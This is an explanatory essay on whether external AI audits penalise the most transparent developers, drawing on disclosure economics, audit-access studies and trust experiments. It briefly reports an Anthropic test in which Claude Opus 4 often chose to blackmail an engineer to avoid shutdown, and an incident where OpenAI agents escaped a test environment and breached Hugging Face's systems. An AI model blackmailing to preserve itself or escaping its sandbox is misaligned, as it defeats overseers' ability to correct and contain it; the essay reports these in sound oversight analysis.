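# Do External AI Audits Penalize the Most Transparent Systems?

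## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An AI audit checks an AI system, or what its developer says about it, against a law, an industry norm, or the developer's own promises. The audit is external if someone outside the developer does it. External auditors have found racial bias in facial recognition software and in a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Several governments now require audits of some AI systems.

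Auditors can only check what they can see, and developers differ in how much they show. Some publish test results, source code or the trained model itself, while others release little beyond a product. This has led to a worry that auditors mostly examine the developers that show the most, that rivals who show little have no faults on record, and that developers learn from this to show less.

The worry reached the business press in May 2025, after Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report described a test, set in a fictional company, in which the model often chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Alarmed headlines and criticism on social media followed. The journalist Goldman (2025) asked in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Specialists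 have a related concern. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of audits for the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing* and warn that, if only some take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that the others avoid.

### Who audits, and on whose terms

The term "external" has no settled meaning in work on AI audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves it for outside auditors whom the developer hires. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses it in almost the opposite sense, for people who have no contract with the company they examine. For this claim, the useful distinction is whether the developer consents to the audit, because consent largely determines what an auditor can see.

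In an invited audit, the developer agrees to the check and grants access, which can be deep but is on the developer's terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

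Researchers, journalists or campaigners carry out uninvited audits without consent, using whatever they can reach. They usually have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. They can also face legal trouble. Raji and colleagues list a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising, legal threats from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and subpoenas from the facial recognition company Clearview AI to civil society groups.

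Regulators have legal power to run audits, so their audits depend much less on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, regulators can demand that the largest platforms explain the design and logic of the systems that recommend posts.

Auditors in other industries rarely depend on what a firm chooses to expose. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, including ones for financial statements, organic food, clinical trials and nursing homes. All thirteen gave auditors some access to confidential material, such as site visits, patient records or emissions data. The ten third-party schemes also chose their targets by rule. Five covered every firm in their scope, and the rest selected firms by random draw, risk or complaints. Firms under these schemes cannot avoid an audit by publishing less, although doing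 so can still help where complaints trigger audits, because someone has to notice a fault before complaining about it. AI auditors had nothing comparable in 2022. Raji and colleagues called the lack of access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. They added that organisations seldom disclose that they use an algorithm, which makes it hard to find targets to audit.

### What a developer can expose

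| Material | What outsiders can check with it | Who can do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Whether the source exists and supports the answer | Any user with time to read |
| Logs and written reasoning (records of what the system did, and the text a model writes on the way to an answer) | What happened in a particular case | Users, for what the product shows them; otherwise invited auditors and regulators |
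| Source code | Which rules and components shape an output | Programmers, as far as the release is complete |
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | The model's inner workings, and its behaviour in tests the developer does not control | For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, specialists with enough hardware; otherwise invited auditors |
| Training data | Gaps, privacy problems, where the data came from | Data specialists, if the developer publishes it or lets them in |
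| Test results | Whether the methods support the conclusions | Any informed reader; repeating the tests takes access to the model |
| Incident reports | Which faults occurred in real use | The public or only a regulator, depending on where the developer files them |

These materials give an auditor different kinds of evidence. Cen and Alur note that the same training data can yield many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data usually cannot tell how the finished system behaves. They treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it gives direct evidence about the system in use, but an auditor cannot learn the developer's intentions or working practices from it. Researchers have begun to measure how much each further layer of access adds, and the amount varies with the task.

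Some audits need no access to the model. A centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the system card (the technical report a developer publishes on how it built and tested a model) for two of Anthropic's 2026 models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how far outsiders could verify what it reports. Such reviewers would have nothing to examine if a developer published no card.

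Openness also comes in degrees. The social network X has published much of the code that selects posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced each decision in the finished timeline back through that code and found 13 dead ends, places where the running system depends on a model, a list or a setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X is therefore transparent compared with platforms that publish no code, but opaque on the decisions that matter most to its users. Publishing the code allowed auditors to list these gaps publicly, which they could not do for a platform that keeps all its code private.

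On some subjects, developers hardly differ in how much they disclose, which leaves little to compare. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Laws that require disclosure also reduce the differences between developers. The Institute for Law and AI notes that California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and requires the most advanced ones to publish safety frameworks.

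### Openness to regulators and openness to the public

The audience for a developer's disclosures matters as much as their content. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which reveals the decision criteria to the people the system evaluates. Talbert worries that people will game criteria they know. Once people understood how credit scores worked, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone more creditworthy.

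Talbert regards publishing the criteria as risky when three conditions all hold: the people being scored have strong reasons to game the system, they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and the score measures something other than the outcome it stands for. Talbert then recommends showing the details to regulators, auditors and vetted researchers in a secure setting, as the US Census Bureau already does with sensitive data. Talbert concedes that people find it harder to contest a decision when they cannot see how the system reached it. The arrangement also requires an agency that can interpret what it receives.

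People gaming a system that scores them is a different harm from a penalty on the developer, and the essay offers no evidence about the second. Its distinction between disclosure to the public and disclosure to regulators still matters for testing the claim, because material that only a regulator sees can lead to a fine but not to press coverage. A developer may therefore be open with regulators but not with the public, or the reverse, and a study that gives each developer a single transparency score would miss this. The Digital Services Act already gives different audiences different access. The public gets a plain-language account of the main factors behind recommendations, vetted researchers can apply for non-public data, and regulators can demand explanations.

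### Four links in the chain

The claim that audits penalise transparency joins four separate statements, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the next.

The selection claim is that auditors choose transparent systems more often than the systems' risk or reach would explain. Evidence would support it if, of two similar products, the more open one regularly drew more audits, or if auditors arrived when a developer published its material and left when the developer withdrew it. Equal audit rates would count against it. Raw counts of audits are weak evidence because they can have several explanations. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one inspected source code, which may be because auditors had little interest in code or because hardly any was available to them.

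Part of the claim is that auditors find more faults with the same effort when they can see more of a system. Researchers can test this by giving equally skilled teams different amounts of access to the same system and counting the faults each team finds. If the team with less access found just as many, this part of the claim would fail.

Consequences are harder to observe, because a disclosure penalty exists only if the faults an audit finds hurt the discloser more than silence hurts a similar rival. Goldman's article reports criticism of Anthropic for what it revealed, but also of OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card and of Google for a late and "meager" one. It does not measure which company lost more. Evidence for the link would include disclosers losing more sales, paying more in fines or seeing their share prices fall further than comparable silent firms. The link would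 fail if customers treated silence as a bad sign and penalized the silent firm just as much. Brundage and colleagues expect developers who pass rigorous audits to gain an edge with governments and regulated industries, which would be a reward rather than a penalty.

The last link is that developers respond to this penalty by disclosing less. A general decline in openness is weak evidence for it, since developers have other reasons to disclose less. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) attributes growing secrecy to competition, and Brundage and colleagues note that some companies withhold details that could help criminals. Timing rules out the OpenAI and Google lapses, which came before Anthropic's report and so cannot have been reactions to its reception. Stronger evidence would be a developer that cut back soon after being penalized for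 a disclosure, while similar developers that had not been penalized carried on as before.

### A worked example

Suppose two products have 100 faults each, equally serious. The transparent one faces an audit with probability 0.8, and an audit finds half of its faults. The opaque one faces an audit with probability 0.4, and an audit finds a tenth. If auditors publish everything they find, the expected numbers of published faults are:

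- transparent product: 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40
- opaque product: 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4

The transparent product appears ten times as faulty as the opaque one, though the two are equally faulty. Selection contributes a factor of 2 (0.8 against 0.4) and detection a factor of 5 (0.5 against 0.1), which multiply to 10. If auditors selected both products at a rate of 0.8, the opaque one's expected count would rise only from 4 to 8. If they instead kept their current selection rates but could detect faults equally well in both, it would rise from 4 to 20. With these numbers, a rule that equalized selection but not access would leave most of the gap.

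The distortion can also reverse a ranking. A transparent product with 50 faults would have an expected 20 published, five times as many as the opaque product with 100 faults, which would have an expected 4. The transparent product would have to have only 10 faults for its expected published count to be as low as the opaque product's.

This arithmetic does not yet show a penalty. If each published fault cost its developer one unit of money, the transparent developer would be 36 units worse off than the opaque one, but only if the opaque developer lost nothing by not publishing its faults. If wary customers took 36 units of business away from the opaque developer, the penalty would be zero and neither developer would have a financial reason to change its policy.

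### Popularity, risk and cheap access

The main rival explanation is that auditors choose systems that have many users, could do serious harm if faulty, and are cheap to test, rather than choosing them for their transparency as such. In the example, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would be unremarkable if the transparent product had ten times as many users. Cheap access is easy to confuse with transparency, but a system can have one without the other. Anyone can test a popular chatbot for the price of a subscription even if its developer publishes nothing about it, while a large open-weight model may need expensive hardware.

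Twitter (now X) shows how much easy access can matter. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) explains that the network became the standard source for social media research because its data interface was convenient, not because it was the most popular network. After Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, it charged a steep price for that data. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), research slowly began to shift to other networks. This looks like selection by ease of access, with two reservations. Much of this research examined users and their posts rather than auditing Twitter's own systems. Users were also gradually leaving, so popularity and access changed together.

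A fair test therefore compares systems that differ in what their developers expose but are alike in reach, potential harm and cost of testing. Following one system before and after a change in openness also helps, provided other factors stay roughly constant. Researchers also need to check which came first, because scrutiny can cause openness as well as follow from it. In response to concerns about its image-cropping tool, Twitter published the tool's code and invited outsiders to look for bias in it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside researchers and Twitter's own team then confirmed that the tool favoured white faces. A simple count of faults found in open systems would include this case, even though suspicion of the fault came before the openness.

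Counts of published audits can also exaggerate auditors' preference for auditing transparent systems, because they leave out audits whose findings stay private. Developers usually grant access to non-public material through private contracts and can influence whether the findings are published, so a developer with no published audits may have undergone several.

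## Economic models of disclosure under the threat of audit

The earliest economic models of disclosure predict that sellers benefit from openness. If buyers know that a seller has information but discloses none of it, they suspect the worst, so any seller with better news gains by disclosing it. Later economists added disclosure costs, activists, regulators and uncertainty about what the seller knows, and found cases in which sellers do better by staying silent.

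### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose five AI developers have each run the same safety test. If buyers saw the results, they would value the five products at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know these five values but not which developer has which. Publishing is free, and nobody can fake a result.

If five developers with products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60, for each product. The developers with products worth 80 and 100 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent developer's product is worth 20, 40 or 60, so they pay only 40 for it. The developer whose product is worth 60 now publishes, which lowers the price of the remaining two products to 30, so the developer whose product is worth 40 publishes as well. Only the developer with the worst product has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product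 is worth 20.

Economists call this process unravelling and trace it to two papers from 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* analyses what sellers choose to reveal about their goods. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people judge silence this harshly.

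Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, point to two reasons why unravelling can stop early. One, from a 1983 paper by Verrecchia, is that disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers 25. When all are silent, each is priced at 60, so only the developer worth 100 gains by publishing, because it keeps 75. The price of a silent developer then falls to 50, and the developer worth 80 publishes too, because it keeps 55. The price then falls to 40 and the process stops, because the developer worth 60 would keep only 35. If publishing cost 55, nobody would publish.

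If developers are audited when they disclose but not when they stay silent, the audit would work like a cost of disclosure. A moderate cost keeps middling developers silent while the best still publish, so a disclosure penalty can exist even where the leading developers are open. This assumes that audits cost every developer the same. They usually cost more for developers with more faults, which would weaken the effect on the best ones.

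The other reason is that outsiders may not know whether the developer has any information. Dye made this argument in 1985, and Shin developed it in 2003. Suppose publishing is free again, but each developer has run the test with probability one half and buyers cannot tell who has. There are now ten equally likely cases. In five of them the developer has no results, and its product is worth 60 on average. In two more the developer has a result of 20 or 40 and hides it. The average over these seven cases is about 51, so buyers pay that much for a product with no published result. A developer with a result of 60 or more publishes it, while one with a result of 20 hides it and sells its product for about 51.

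Developers gain less from hiding a poor result as testing becomes more common. If buyers thought that 90 per cent of developers had run the test, they would pay only about 34 for a system with no published result, and only a developer with a result of 20 would hide it. A rule that made every developer run the test could therefore lead developers to publish their results without requiring them to, provided outsiders knew about the rule.

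### An activist who punishes selective good news

Lyon and Maxwell added an auditor to this kind of model. They had noticed that activists often attack companies that advertise their good deeds and leave worse companies alone. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave the oil company BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising. Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad news.

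In this model, a firm has two activities. Each one succeeds with probability *r* and adds *u* to the firm's value, or fails and adds a smaller amount, *d*. The manager learns each activity's outcome with probability *θ* and wants investors to value the firm highly. The manager can withhold results but cannot lie about them. If the manager publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability *α*, the activist proves that the manager was hiding a failure and inflicts a loss of *P*, for example through a boycott.

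The penalty therefore applies only when the manager knows of one success and one failure and publishes just the success. A firm pays the activist nothing if it publishes both results, however bad the failure, or if it publishes nothing.

If *u* = 100, *d* = 0 and *θ* = 0.5, a manager who knows of one success and one failure makes the firm worth exactly 100 by publishing both. Without an activist, every such manager publishes only the success, because investors then think the other activity may have succeeded too. The most a manager could gain by greenwashing in this way is *u* − *d*, or 100. If the expected penalty *αP* is at least that large, nobody greenwashes, and firms divide according to their chance of success, at *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), or two thirds here.

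- A firm with *r* = 0.5 publishes both results. Investors would value it at about 67 if it were silent, and openness makes it worth 100.
- A firm with *r* = 0.8 publishes nothing. Investors already expect it to do well and value it at about 127 when it is silent, so admitting to a failure would lower its value.

With smaller penalties, firms differ in how much they disclose. When the expected penalty is 30, firms with *r* below 0.3 publish both results, those between about 0.46 and 0.82 publish only the success, and those above about 0.92 publish nothing. In the gaps between these ranges, managers choose at random between the two neighbouring strategies.

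More pressure from activists thus makes weak performers disclose more and can silence strong ones. Lyon and Maxwell call the firms that disclose more "informed browns" and those that go quiet "uninformed greens", because the manager's knowledge matters as well as the firm's record. If investors think a manager almost certainly knows the results (*θ* = 0.9), the dividing line rises from 0.67 to 0.91, and far fewer firms can benefit from silence. As *θ* approaches 1, every firm with a mixed record discloses fully. Strong firms whose known results are all good publish them in any case. In the model, performance and disclosure therefore have no simple relation, which could help explain conflicting evidence on which firms disclose environmental information.

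Applied to AI, the model implies that a developer risks a penalty for publishing flattering test results while hiding bad ones, not for transparency in general. A strong developer may respond by publishing neither. The model predicts no penalty from the activist for a developer that voluntarily publishes an embarrassing result, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test. If such a developer loses more than silent rivals do, the cause lies outside the model. The model also cannot explain how activists pick targets, because its activist follows a fixed rule. Lyon and Maxwell chose a fixed rule because economists have no accepted account of what activists want.

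### When explainability helps the regulator

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) presents a model that includes every step in the argument that audits penalize transparency. A firm runs an algorithm that may harm society without the firm's knowledge, such as a pricing algorithm that learns to collude with competitors' algorithms. A regulator can audit the firm and fine it. The firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm, meaning how easily people can identify misconduct in it. Explainability helps the firm find and fix faults before an audit, but it may also help the regulator prove them.

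The firm chooses *x* and *p* to minimize its expected cost:

*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*,*p*) + (1 − *p*) *m* *η*(*x*) *F*

- *x* is the explainability of the algorithm, between 0 and 1. Its natural level, which the firm would choose if there were no regulation, is *x*₀.
- *C*(*x*) is the cost of moving away from *x*₀ in either direction. It includes engineering work and any loss of accuracy.
- *p* is the probability of compliance, that is, of no misconduct.
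- *Ψ*(*x*,*p*) is the cost of achieving that probability. It rises ever more steeply with *p*. Greater explainability lowers it, and also lowers the cost of each further improvement in compliance.
- *m* is the probability that the regulator audits the firm.
- *η*(*x*) is the probability that an audit proves misconduct where there is some. It may rise with *x* and never falls.
- *F* is the fine.

The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays the fine only if the algorithm misbehaves, the regulator audits it and the audit succeeds. The regulator chooses *m* to minimize (1 − *mη*(*x*))(1 − *p*)*K* + *γ*(*m*), where *K* is the harm to society from misconduct that nobody stops and *γ*(*m*) is the cost of auditing.

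To find the firm's best *x*, hold *p* and *m* fixed and raise *x* slightly. The first term changes at the rate *C*′(*x*). The second changes at the rate *Ψ*ₓ, which is negative because explainability makes compliance cheaper. The third rises at the rate (1 − *p*)*mη*′(*x*)*F*, where *η*′(*x*) measures how much more accurate audits become. At the cheapest *x* the three rates add up to zero, so:

*C*′(*x*) = −*Ψ*ₓ − (1 − *p*) *m* *η*′(*x*) *F*

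The right-hand side is the saving on compliance minus the increase in the expected fine. If it is positive, the firm makes its algorithm more explainable than *x*₀. If it is negative, the firm obfuscates, spending money to make the algorithm harder to understand.

Suppose the fine is 10, the firm complies with probability 0.8 and the regulator audits with probability 0.5. If the firm has misbehaved, an audit proves it with probability 0.2 when the algorithm is opaque and 0.7 when it is explainable. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 for the opaque version and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7 for the explainable one. The explainable version's expected fine is three and a half times as high, even though the firm is equally likely to misbehave with either version.

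This calculation leaves out how explainability helps the firm itself. If understanding its algorithm let the firm raise its compliance from 0.8 to about 0.94, the expected fine would return to 0.2. Whether explainability pays would then depend on how much the extra compliance costs.

#### When the regulator cannot see explainability in advance

Lambin and Raizonville first assume that the regulator does not know *x* before auditing, so it cannot use *x* to choose targets. Under this assumption, any penalty comes only from detection.

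Proposition 1 states that the firm invests in explainability if this cuts compliance costs a lot and does little to make audits more accurate. Otherwise it obfuscates. With the simple cost functions in the appendix, the firm invests as long as *η*′(*x*), the gain in audit accuracy *η* from more explainability *x*, is smaller than *η*³*KF*/4. If *KF* = 4, a regulator whose audits succeed 80 per cent of the time can gain up to 5 percentage points of accuracy from each 0.1 increase in *x* before the firm prefers to obfuscate. If audits succeed 30 per cent of the time, the limit is only about a quarter of a percentage point. Weak auditors who depend heavily on the firm's openness are therefore the most likely to make firms obfuscate. A larger fine favours explainability in this formula, because it also gives the firm more reason to comply.

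Proposition 2 covers algorithms so opaque that audits never succeed at *x*₀. The regulator gains nothing by auditing them, so it does not audit. The firm then faces no threat of a fine, so it invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville see this as an explanation for why so many machine-learning systems are black boxes.

Proposition 3 concerns a remedy, a legal minimum for explainability. Where explainability makes audits much more accurate, no firm will invest in it voluntarily, so the legal minimum would determine how explainable algorithms are. Such a law would need a workable way to define and measure explainability, which Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge is a hurdle.

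#### When the regulator can see it

Now suppose that firms must disclose *x* before the regulator decides whom to audit. The firm has to consider how its choice will change *m*, and its condition gains a term:

*C*′(*x*) = −*Ψ*ₓ − (1 − *p*) *F* [*η*′(*x*)*m* + *η*(*x*)*m*′(*x*)]

Here *m*′(*x*) is the change in audit frequency as explainability rises. If it is negative, disclosure encourages explainability, and if it is positive, disclosure discourages it. Three effects determine its sign. An explainable algorithm is cheaper to keep compliant, so the regulator expects less misconduct and audits less. Audits of it are also more likely to succeed, which gives the regulator a reason to audit more. But accurate audits also deter misconduct better, so the regulator needs fewer of them.

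Proposition 4 covers the case in which explainability does not affect audit accuracy and only leads the regulator to expect less misconduct. A firm can then use explainability to show that it will comply, and mandatory disclosure always raises both explainability and compliance.

Proposition 5 describes regulatory opportunism, in which the regulator audits explainable systems more often because those audits are more likely to succeed. This happens when explainability makes audits much more accurate but does little to lower the cost of compliance, and when the fine is small, which leaves plenty of misconduct to catch. Mandatory disclosure then leads firms to make their systems less explainable and to comply less than they would if the regulator could not see how explainable each system is.

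The worked case shows how much depends on the regulator's response:

| Version of the algorithm | Audit probability | Chance that an audit proves misconduct | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Explainable, same audit rate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Explainable, opportunistic regulator | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Explainable, regulator trusts the signal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

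The regulator would have to cut its audit rate for the open firm from 50 to about 14 per cent for the explainable version to cost no more in fines than the opaque one. Smaller cuts would still leave the explainable version with higher fines, so a finding that auditors visit open firms less often would not be enough to rule out a penalty for transparency.

Fixing the probability of compliance, *p*, at 0.8 simplifies the calculation, but a firm that complies this often is unlikely to be a victim of opportunism. With the cost functions in the appendix, the regulator audits explainable systems more often only if firms comply less than half the time. Above that level, disclosure lowers the audit rate. The model therefore suggests that opportunism is most likely in industries where misconduct is common and fines are low.

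Lambin and Raizonville suggest that lawmakers could write the regulator's goals so that they do not depend on how easy a system is to audit. Requiring firms to prove their innocence would also help, because an opaque firm would then struggle to defend itself. In the current model, the regulator must prove guilt and never punishes an innocent firm. The disclosure penalty therefore consists entirely of fines for real misconduct, and it is unfair only because opaque firms pay less for the same misconduct. The model has a single firm facing a regulator, so it does not show how a journalist would choose between two competing products.

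The paper has since appeared in a journal as *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025). In the abstract, Lambin and Raizonville report the same main results and warn that audits may encourage the spread of black-box algorithms. Both versions are theoretical and include no estimate of how strongly explainability affects real audits.

### Confessing a fault, and looking for one

The law can also make it worthwhile for firms to report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell published the standard model of self-reporting in 1994. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator catches 30 per cent of silent firms, so a silent firm pays 30 on average. If the regulator charges firms 29 for confessing, they all confess. This deters violations nearly as well, while the regulator saves the cost of investigating and firms avoid the risk of a large fine.

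The discount on the fine for confessing has to be much larger for opaque firms. If the full fine is 100 and the regulator would catch a silent firm only 5 per cent of the time, the firm can expect to pay 5 on average by staying silent, so it will confess only if the discounted fine is below 5. A uniform discount of half would not persuade either firm to confess.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms already know what they have done wrong. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study firms that have to investigate to find out. Their first example is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which spent heavily on a review of its own operations and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on what Coors disclosed, although it would never have known of the violations otherwise.

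An internal investigation leaves documents and witnesses that make it easier for the regulator to prove a violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which the regulator detects a harm 30 per cent of the time if the firm has investigated and 15 per cent if it has not. If the harm is 100, the fine must be about 333 for a firm that has investigated to expect to pay 100. With the same fine, a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 50.

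This discourages investigation in two ways. If repairs would cost 60, society gains 40 from finding and fixing the problem, minus the cost of investigating. But the firm would pay 60 for repairs to avoid an expected fine of 50, so it prefers not to investigate. If repairs would cost 120, they are not worth making, and investigating only raises the firm's expected fine from 50 to 100. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes a company that would rather not learn whether its smokestack scrubber is faulty, even though repairs would be cheap.

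Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to charge higher fines to firms that did not investigate. They propose three substitutes because regulators usually cannot observe how hard a firm looked.

The regulator could base the fine on how it found the violation, and charge less when there is a revealing document. In the paper's example, 70 per cent of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with such a document, compared with 20 per cent of the other firms that get caught. The expected fine equals the harm for both kinds of firm if the fine is four thirds of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. (The paper gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the calculation works only with four thirds.)

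The regulator could also lower fines for firms that disclose what they find, since a firm has to investigate before it has anything to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may confess to minor violations so that the regulator overlooks serious ones. They also doubt that confessions save as much money as the simpler model implies. The regulator has to stay ready to investigate, and some firms will have nothing to confess because they never looked.

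Their last proposal is to punish ignorance with an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have repaired if it had known. Criminal law usually punishes knowledge instead.

Applied to AI developers, this work suggests that the penalty affects their decisions about testing, before they decide what to disclose. A developer that expects auditors or courts to obtain its internal test results may run fewer tests. It could still publish every result it had, so it would not appear to be disclosing less.

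### What auditors are paid to find

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models what makes auditors invest in skill, which the models so far take as given. It has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A high-quality auditor detects unsafe development 60 per cent of the time in the main example, but loses 1 on each company. A low-quality auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Companies can see their auditor's quality before they decide whether to be safe, but the government cannot tell high-quality auditors from low-quality ones.

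The government could pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies soon learn to behave safely under good auditors and unsafely under bad ones. Good auditors then have nobody to catch, so they collect no bounty and lose 1, while bad auditors break even. As a result, auditors stop investing in quality and companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. report that larger bounties do not solve the problem.

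The recommended scheme, called vigilant incentives, has the government pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor is found to have missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose companies behave safely now earns 0.2, while a bad auditor loses the payment and earns nothing. In simulations, many, but not all, auditors become good ones where the risk is high enough to justify it. The scheme can also slow companies down needlessly where the risk is low, and it works only if the government watches for incidents closely enough to discover what auditors missed.

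This model does not directly test whether auditors single out transparent companies, because its companies do not differ in transparency and its auditors cannot choose their clients. But it suggests how payment could affect that choice. Auditors paid only for the faults they find have a reason to look where faults are easy to see. Taking money back for missed faults gives auditors a reason to examine opaque systems closely, but auditors who could choose their clients might refuse to audit those systems. The government would therefore need to assign auditors to companies under such a scheme. Journalists and academics are more like auditors paid only for the faults they find, since they gain from publishing faults and rarely suffer for those they miss.

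### When theory predicts a penalty and when a reward

Taken together, the models imply that openness costs a developer money overall if:

extra expected fines and other audit costs > savings on compliance + extra income from customers and investors

With a fine of 10, an opportunistic regulator adds 0.92 to the expected fine of an explainable system (1.12 against 0.20). The developer still gains overall if cheaper compliance and greater customer trust are worth more than 0.92. With a regulator that trusts the signal, the expected fine falls by 0.06, and the developer needs much less benefit from customer trust to gain overall. A study that measures only fines or only sales can therefore mistake a net gain for a net loss, or the reverse.

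The conditions below push the balance one way or the other.

| | Towards a penalty for openness | Towards a reward for openness |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders know | They cannot tell whether a silent developer has test results | They know that it has results and that publishing them is cheap |
| What the developer publishes | Good results only, while activists look for hidden failures | Good and bad results, when outsiders expected little of it |
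| What openness makes easier | Mainly proving faults from outside | Mainly preventing faults from inside |
| How the regulator chooses targets | It goes where cases are easiest to prove | It takes openness as a sign of compliance and audits much less |
| The fine for a fault the developer reports | More than the average cost of staying silent | Less than the average cost of staying silent |
| Records of internal tests | They raise the chance of a fine and earn no discount | They lower the fine, or ignorance raises it |

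## Experiments on how people treat silence and how auditors behave

Unravelling happens only if buyers treat silence as bad news, and audits threaten a firm only if auditors report what they find. Researchers have tested these assumptions in experiments on players in a laboratory game, people judging others who use AI at work, and factories in western India, so whether a result applies to AI developers depends on what caused that result.

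### Do people read silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple game. A sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then had to act without knowing what a silent sender was hiding. Full unravelling did not occur. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

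Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. These expectations were correct on average, which largely explains why bad news stayed hidden. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged silent senders rather than played carelessly.

The earlier example of five developers, with products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, shows how such misjudgement can affect a market. Suppose publishing is free, but half the buyers pay the overall average of 60 for any product without a published result, while the other half work out which developers are silent. The developers with products worth 20 and 40 then both stay silent. The first half of buyers pay 60 for their products and the second half pay 30, so the average price is 45. By staying silent, the worst developer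 gets 25 more than its product is worth, and the next one gets 5 more.

This result supports part of the consequence link. A developer with a bad result can lose more by publishing it than by hiding it, because buyers do not fully punish silence. Developers with good results still gain by publishing, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a general penalty for openness. It also cannot show whether auditors prefer transparent targets, because it had no auditor and revealing something did not make a sender's other faults easier to find.

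For AI, the effect of feedback matters more than the average result. A company that tries several AI products on its own work soon learns how well they perform, but it is much less likely to learn what a developer found in unpublished tests for rare or dangerous faults. Buyers may therefore stay too trusting about safety for longer than about everyday quality. Audits of opaque systems could correct this by showing buyers what developers had not disclosed.

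### Owning up, and being found out

A person who stays silent also risks exposure by someone else. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared disclosure with exposure by others for people who use AI in their work, and tested whether disclosing it makes others trust them less. The tasks ranged from communications and analytics to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosure consistently lowered trust.

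Exposure by a third party lowered trust even more. As with the fines in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the incentive to stay silent depends on how likely exposure is, so even a large loss of trust may not persuade people to disclose if outsiders rarely discover what they hid.

All of these experiments concern people who disclose using AI, not developers who disclose faults in AI systems, and the reasons for the loss of trust suggest that the two cases could differ a good deal. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined those reasons through written interviews and then an experiment in which participants judged a described situation. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic, and this lowered trust. A further experiment repeated the result. In one of their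 examples, a human resources manager admits using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Colleagues may feel that the manager has avoided the human judgement they expected.

Nobody expects an AI company to avoid AI, so this explanation does not apply directly. A developer that publishes a fault may even seem more committed to its work, because it looked for the fault and accepted some embarrassment. But customers learn something about the product itself from a published fault, which is not necessarily true of an admission of AI use. A developer could therefore lose customers over a serious fault even if they admired its honesty.

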